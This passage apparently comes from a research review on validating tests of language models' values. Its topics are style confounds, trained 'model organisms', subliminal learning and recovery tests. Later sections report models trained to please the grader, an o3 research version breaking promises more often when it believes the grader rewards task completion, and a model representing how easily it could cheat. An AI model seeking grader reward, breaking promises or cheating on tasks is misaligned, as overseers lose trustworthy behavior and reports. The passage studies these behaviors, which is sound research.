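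That is very low, but it may be realistic. Prepared answers that expressed the same value were no closer in probability than answers grouped at random. Song and colleagues interpret this as a lack of stable dispositions, but a measure that depended mostly on the answers' length and wording would give the same result.

The human ratings partly answer this objection. When people rated the same answers, the value tags explained 8.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. The answers therefore do differ in the values they express, even if log-probabilities are a poor way to detect a model's response to those differences. The human ratings showed no significant grouping by personality trait, so the low agreement on traits is weaker evidence against the questionnaires.

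Another reply is that a model's values may depend on context. A model might favor honesty over kindness when a user asks about a medical diagnosis, but kindness over honesty when asked about a friend's singing. A questionnaire that averages over such cases would predict neither answer well. The design described earlier for dilemmas, which varies both situations and wordings, can distinguish context-dependent values from a weak measure.

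| Different versions of one situation | Different situations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | A weak measure, or no stable preference |
| Agree | Disagree | A preference that depends on context |
| Agree | Agree, but not with the questionnaire | The questionnaire measures something else |

The middle row needs one more check because researchers could explain away any failed prediction by saying that behavior depends on context. If the model is honest about serious matters and kind about trivial ones, they should be able to predict its answers to new questions, such as one about a legal risk or one about a haircut.

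A model's answers can disagree when the question format changes, even if the context stays the same. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, the second should have to be $100 cheaper to be equally attractive. When the researchers asked the models for this price difference directly, the answers persistently disagreed with the difference between the two estimates. The person's preferences were in the prompt each time, so a change in preferences cannot explain the mismatch. However, these were judgments about a user, and a model's own preferences might be more or less consistent.

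Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favored equal splits in simple games about dividing money, but moved toward choices with higher payoffs when the researchers hid the social setting. The shift could reflect a sensible form of fairness, since equal division matters less when no other person seems to be involved. The models may also have recognized a famous experiment and given the expected answer. An unfamiliar task that clearly affects another person would help separate these explanations.

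In the study by Abels and colleagues, behavior in one game helped predict choices in another, but standard economic tests did not consistently help. Context may also explain this difference. The models may have had different priorities when they faced a partner over several rounds, or the economic tests may have measured preferences poorly. Putting the test questions inside a game, with the same payoffs and the same partner, would show which explanation is right.

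## Testing profiles on models whose values are known

Nobody knows what an ordinary model values, so when a questionnaire and the model's everyday advice disagree, researchers can't tell which is right. They can only compare one imperfect measure with another or check the answers against theory. Economists face the same problem when they ask people what cleaner water is worth to them. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six language models a survey of this kind. Theory predicts that demand falls as the price rises, and that willingness to pay depends on income and on the size of the improvement. The two newest models passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score, yet they differed in convergent validity. Such tests can show that a measure is bad, but not what the correct score is.

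Researchers can check the accuracy of a values test by running it on a known-value model, which has been trained to hold particular values. For example, they train a model to favor honesty over loyalty and then check whether the test recovers that preference. Safety researchers use the broader term *model organism* for a model deliberately trained to show a behavior they want to study.

### Crossing value with style

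It is better to train four versions of one base model, one for each combination of two values and two styles, than to train a single model. A single model trained to be honest might also learn an earnest tone, and the test might detect only the tone. For example, the two values could be honesty and loyalty, and the test could give each model an honesty score from 0 to 100.

| | Plain style | Ornate style | Average |
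|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward A | 70 | 82 | 76 |
| Trained toward B | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Average | 55 | 67 | |

The value effect is 76 − 46 = 30 points, and the style effect is 67 − 55 = 12 points. Ornate writing adds the same 12 points whichever value the model has, so the test separates the values equally well in both styles.

The test still gives misleading comparisons between models that differ in both values and style. The gap is 18 points between a plain A model and an ornate B model, but 42 between an ornate A model and a plain B model. If two ordinary models differ by 10 points, style alone could explain it.

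Each combination needs several training runs, because even a change of random seed can make models distinguishable. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and each combination has $n$ runs, the standard error of either effect is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 6 and four runs per combination, the standard error is 3 points. Asking one model more questions does not reduce the variation between runs.

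The style effect also has two possible causes. The test may reward ornate writing, or training on ornate text may change what the model favors. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) shows that the second explanation is realistic. Brazilek and Dunn wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, each pair differing in one of ten features, such as hedging or emotional language. For each feature, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on either the 100 passages with it or the 100 without it, using five random seeds. To measure the model's stance, they compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers that used mostly the same words but reached different conclusions about animal welfare.

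Nine of the ten features changed the model's stance. Assertive passages strengthened its preference for the pro-welfare answer, while hedged passages weakened it. But not all of these features are purely stylistic. In one pair, a "moral duty" to free a trapped animal becomes a "protocol", which changes the reason for acting as well as the wording.

Researchers could distinguish the two causes by rewriting the plain models' answers in ornate language, without changing the advice, and scoring them again. If the scores rise by 12 points, the test rewards style. If they stay the same, the training probably changed the advice, and subtracting 12 points would overcorrect for style.

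### Varying refusals and ability

A fuller experiment would also train versions of the A and B models that refuse often and versions that rarely refuse. Suppose the plain A model refuses a random 40% of the dilemmas and still favors honesty in 70% of the rest. A test that scores refusals as zero would give it 42, almost the same as the plain B model's 40, so its refusals would look like a change in values.

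To vary ability, researchers could train the same two values, A and B, into separate copies of a smaller and a larger model from one family. The smaller models' scores may be less consistent, but they should still show which value researchers trained into each one. If a smaller model trained on A scores like a larger model trained on B because it misreads the dilemmas, the score also reflects ability.

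Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a related problem with tools that look for a trained behavior inside a model. Two models both showed the target behavior at a rate of 71%, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models, a tool that translates internal activity into words worked better on models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of 0.76. Matching models on the trained behavior therefore does not make them equally easy for such tools to interpret.

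Researchers should decide before training what would count against the test. The test fails if training a value barely changes the score even though separate evidence shows that the training worked, or if the score changes in only one style. It also fails if refusals or ability affect the score as much as the value does. Training toward something unrelated, such as creativity, shouldn't raise the honesty score either.

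### What value training has achieved so far

No published study seems to have crossed value with style in this way. The closest experiments train values or characters separately.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each of 11 characters. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts in character, and they trained each smaller model toward those answers and away from its own. Each smaller model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and they used both as further training data.

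To measure the result, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without naming its choice. A model judge identified the trait from the answer, and the researchers used 25,000 such answers to rate about 150 traits. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training toward a loving character. A sound test should find this convergence, but the judge was also the model that had written the in-character training answers, so it may have been detecting its own version of a loving assistant.

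Some characters, such as the poetic and sarcastic ones, are mainly about manner, while the loving and malicious ones are more about values. Maiya and colleagues did not train a model that was both loving and sarcastic, or both malicious and poetic. When a user asks where to buy steroids in their example, the versions of Llama trained on different characters all refuse, but in different tones. A test that attributed different values to these versions based on their refusals might be measuring only tone.

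The malicious Llama model's score on MMLU, a capability test, also fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while the loving version scored 65.3%. The malicious character was instructed to give subtly misleading information, so the lower score may partly reflect the trained character rather than lost knowledge. Adjusting for MMLU scores could therefore remove some of the difference in values that the profiles should detect.

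Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to training opposite values. They had one model write supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration. They trained models to prefer one side or the other and used GPT-4o to classify the stance of the models' new answers. Because the same model wrote both sides, their styles were probably similar, but the study did not vary style separately.

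The result depended heavily on the training algorithm. When the training data favored support for immigration, DPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it. A test that found no new value in the PPO model would be correct, even though the researchers had tried to instill one. Recovery studies therefore need separate evidence that the training worked.

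Bhatia and colleagues also found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular training datasets differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and hardly at all in stance. Researchers who train a model on ordinary preference data to give it known values may therefore teach it a style instead.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to avoid this by selecting pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They trained eight open models toward each of 15 values and counted how often the value appeared in 6,360 new answers. For Mistral, the averages across values were:

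| Version | No intervention | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Most of the change in the instruction-tuned model came from a prompt that told it to express the value. Its high score is therefore better evidence that it can follow the prompt than that it gained a lasting value from training. A separate model labeled the training data as well as the new answers, so any mistakes it made about a value could affect both.

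Training a model toward a value also changes its style and refusals. Training toward each value made the models more validating and empathic. Training toward empathy, honesty or legality increased refusals of harmful requests, while training toward creativity reduced them. General benchmark scores hardly changed, so changes in ability were less of a problem than changes in style and refusals.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

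*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, might seem to avoid the style problem. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove any visible reference to the trait and train a copy of the original model, called the student, on 10,000 of these examples. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal is, and count how often its answers express the trait.

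Number sequences contain no advice or prose style to imitate, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that a student trained on them may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so a playful manner can spread along with the preference for cats. A favorite animal is also a weak stand-in for a value, because choosing cats does not require giving up anything else that matters.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures each teacher trait's effect on every student trait and finds that an unintended trait can increase more in the student than the teacher's own. If a test detects that unintended trait, its result may describe the student correctly even though it doesn't match the label. Researchers disagree about what causes the transfer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several explanations, including the claim that the effect is a by-product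 of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights.

### Tests scored on recovery

Random preferences make a fairer test than familiar virtues, because a model cannot guess them. A model trained to value honesty might give the same questionnaire answers as an untrained model that knows honesty sounds good. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of fictional characters using randomly assigned weights, then asked them how much weight they gave each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) explains that common sense cannot produce accurate reports in this design.

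These results show that self-reports can contain information about trained preferences. However, a correlation of 0.54 means that the self-reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a character's preferences may not resemble the model's default values.

The most thorough recovery test so far concerns whose wishes a model follows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b. One tried to please users, another OpenAI's leadership, and the third the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. The researchers wanted to know whether a test could identify which version was which.

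The test changes what a model believes about these authorities. In one copy, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They taught another copy the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies write comprehensions, the result is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

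A positive $\Delta$ means that the model favors the grader. Any constant preference for comprehensions adds the same amount to both log-odds and cancels out, so the test can use a style choice to detect a preference between authorities.

On short Python tasks, changing what the model trained to please the grader believed about the grader and users shifted how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. Across the three models, four sets of coding tasks and three opposing authorities, 33 of 36 average gaps favored the authority that the model had learned to please. An earlier test had failed because it described only one authority's wishes. When the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, it would infer that the leadership must agree and change its code. If the researchers hadn't known whom the model was trained to please, they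 might have mistaken this for obedience to European law.

All three exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, not the test. Their explanation is plausible, because separate checks showed that this model had learned its target least well, and its answers had still shifted toward pleasing users compared with the original model's. But if researchers could attribute every unexpected result to poor training, no result could count against a test. To prevent this, they should set a minimum score on the separate checks before seeing the test results.

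The researchers then applied the method to research versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. An early version broke a promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The tests on models with known values support the method for coding style, but applying it to honesty in another model assumes that it works the same way in that case.

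Anthropic reports that its Bloom tool distinguished specially prompted models from the normal Claude model for nine of ten unusual behaviors, but telling two models apart is easier than identifying what one of them values. *AuditBench* (2026) goes further and tests whether an automated investigator can name the hidden behavior in each of 56 models, which cover 14 behaviors in total. A similar collection for values could include models that differ only in style, to measure how often a test finds a value that nobody trained into them.

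### How far trained models resemble ordinary ones

A trained value may be shallow. A model trained on questionnaire items may learn only to answer questionnaires, so *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models on descriptions of Schwartz's values and tests them on both new survey questions and other kinds of behavior. Maiya and colleagues tested how deep the training went by having the original model give the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continue. A classifier recognized the intended character with an F1 score of 0.95 for the fully trained Llama model, compared with 0.79 after only the first stage of training. This shows that the character persists, but not that the model would favor its values when doing so meant giving up something important. Training also leaves goals hard to distinguish from planning, because researchers know what they rewarded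 but not which goal the model acquired.

Trained values can also be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training goal in the internal activity of 33 models, even when the models read unrelated text, and concluded that these signs are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training. A test that detects such a value could still miss one that developed gradually from varied data.

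Judges also should not rely on obvious clues. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tells its judge to ignore value names and score only the recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* similarly examines whether a trained model's behavior, rather than its tone or vocabulary, differs from the base model's.

Researchers disagree about how to make trained models more realistic. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because it can make answers worse. They suggest averaging the trained model's weights with those of the base model:

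$$W=(1-q)W_{\text{base}}+qW_{\text{trained}}$$

A lower $q$ preserves more of the original model but weakens the new behavior. Varying $q$ could also give a recovery test several strengths of the same value. A good honesty score should rise with $q$, provided separate checks show that the preference itself gets stronger.

Unnatural training may especially distort tests that rely on consistent choices. The research note *your model organisms might be fried* reports that most of the trained models it examined had much less coherent preferences than their base models. Some commenters objected that these models were never meant to be normal assistants. That defense is reasonable for studies of extreme behavior but weaker for validating value profiles, which are supposed to work on normal assistants.

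Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. In the study by Brazilek and Dunn, the effect of assertive claims was 0.192 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.013 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where it could be due to chance. The two models differ in more than size, but the result is a reason to repeat recovery tests on larger models before relying on the tests.

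### Checking inside the model

A model's internal activity could provide a check that does not depend on writing style. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic result on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easily it could cheat on them. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe that only predicts behavior, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

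Suppressing a model's representation of the grader doesn't show that the model values the grader's approval. The model needs that representation to know what the task requires, so suppressing it could remove knowledge instead of motivation. Researchers could test the internal measure on models with known values by training two models to understand the grader equally well but favor different authorities, then checking whether the measure distinguishes them.
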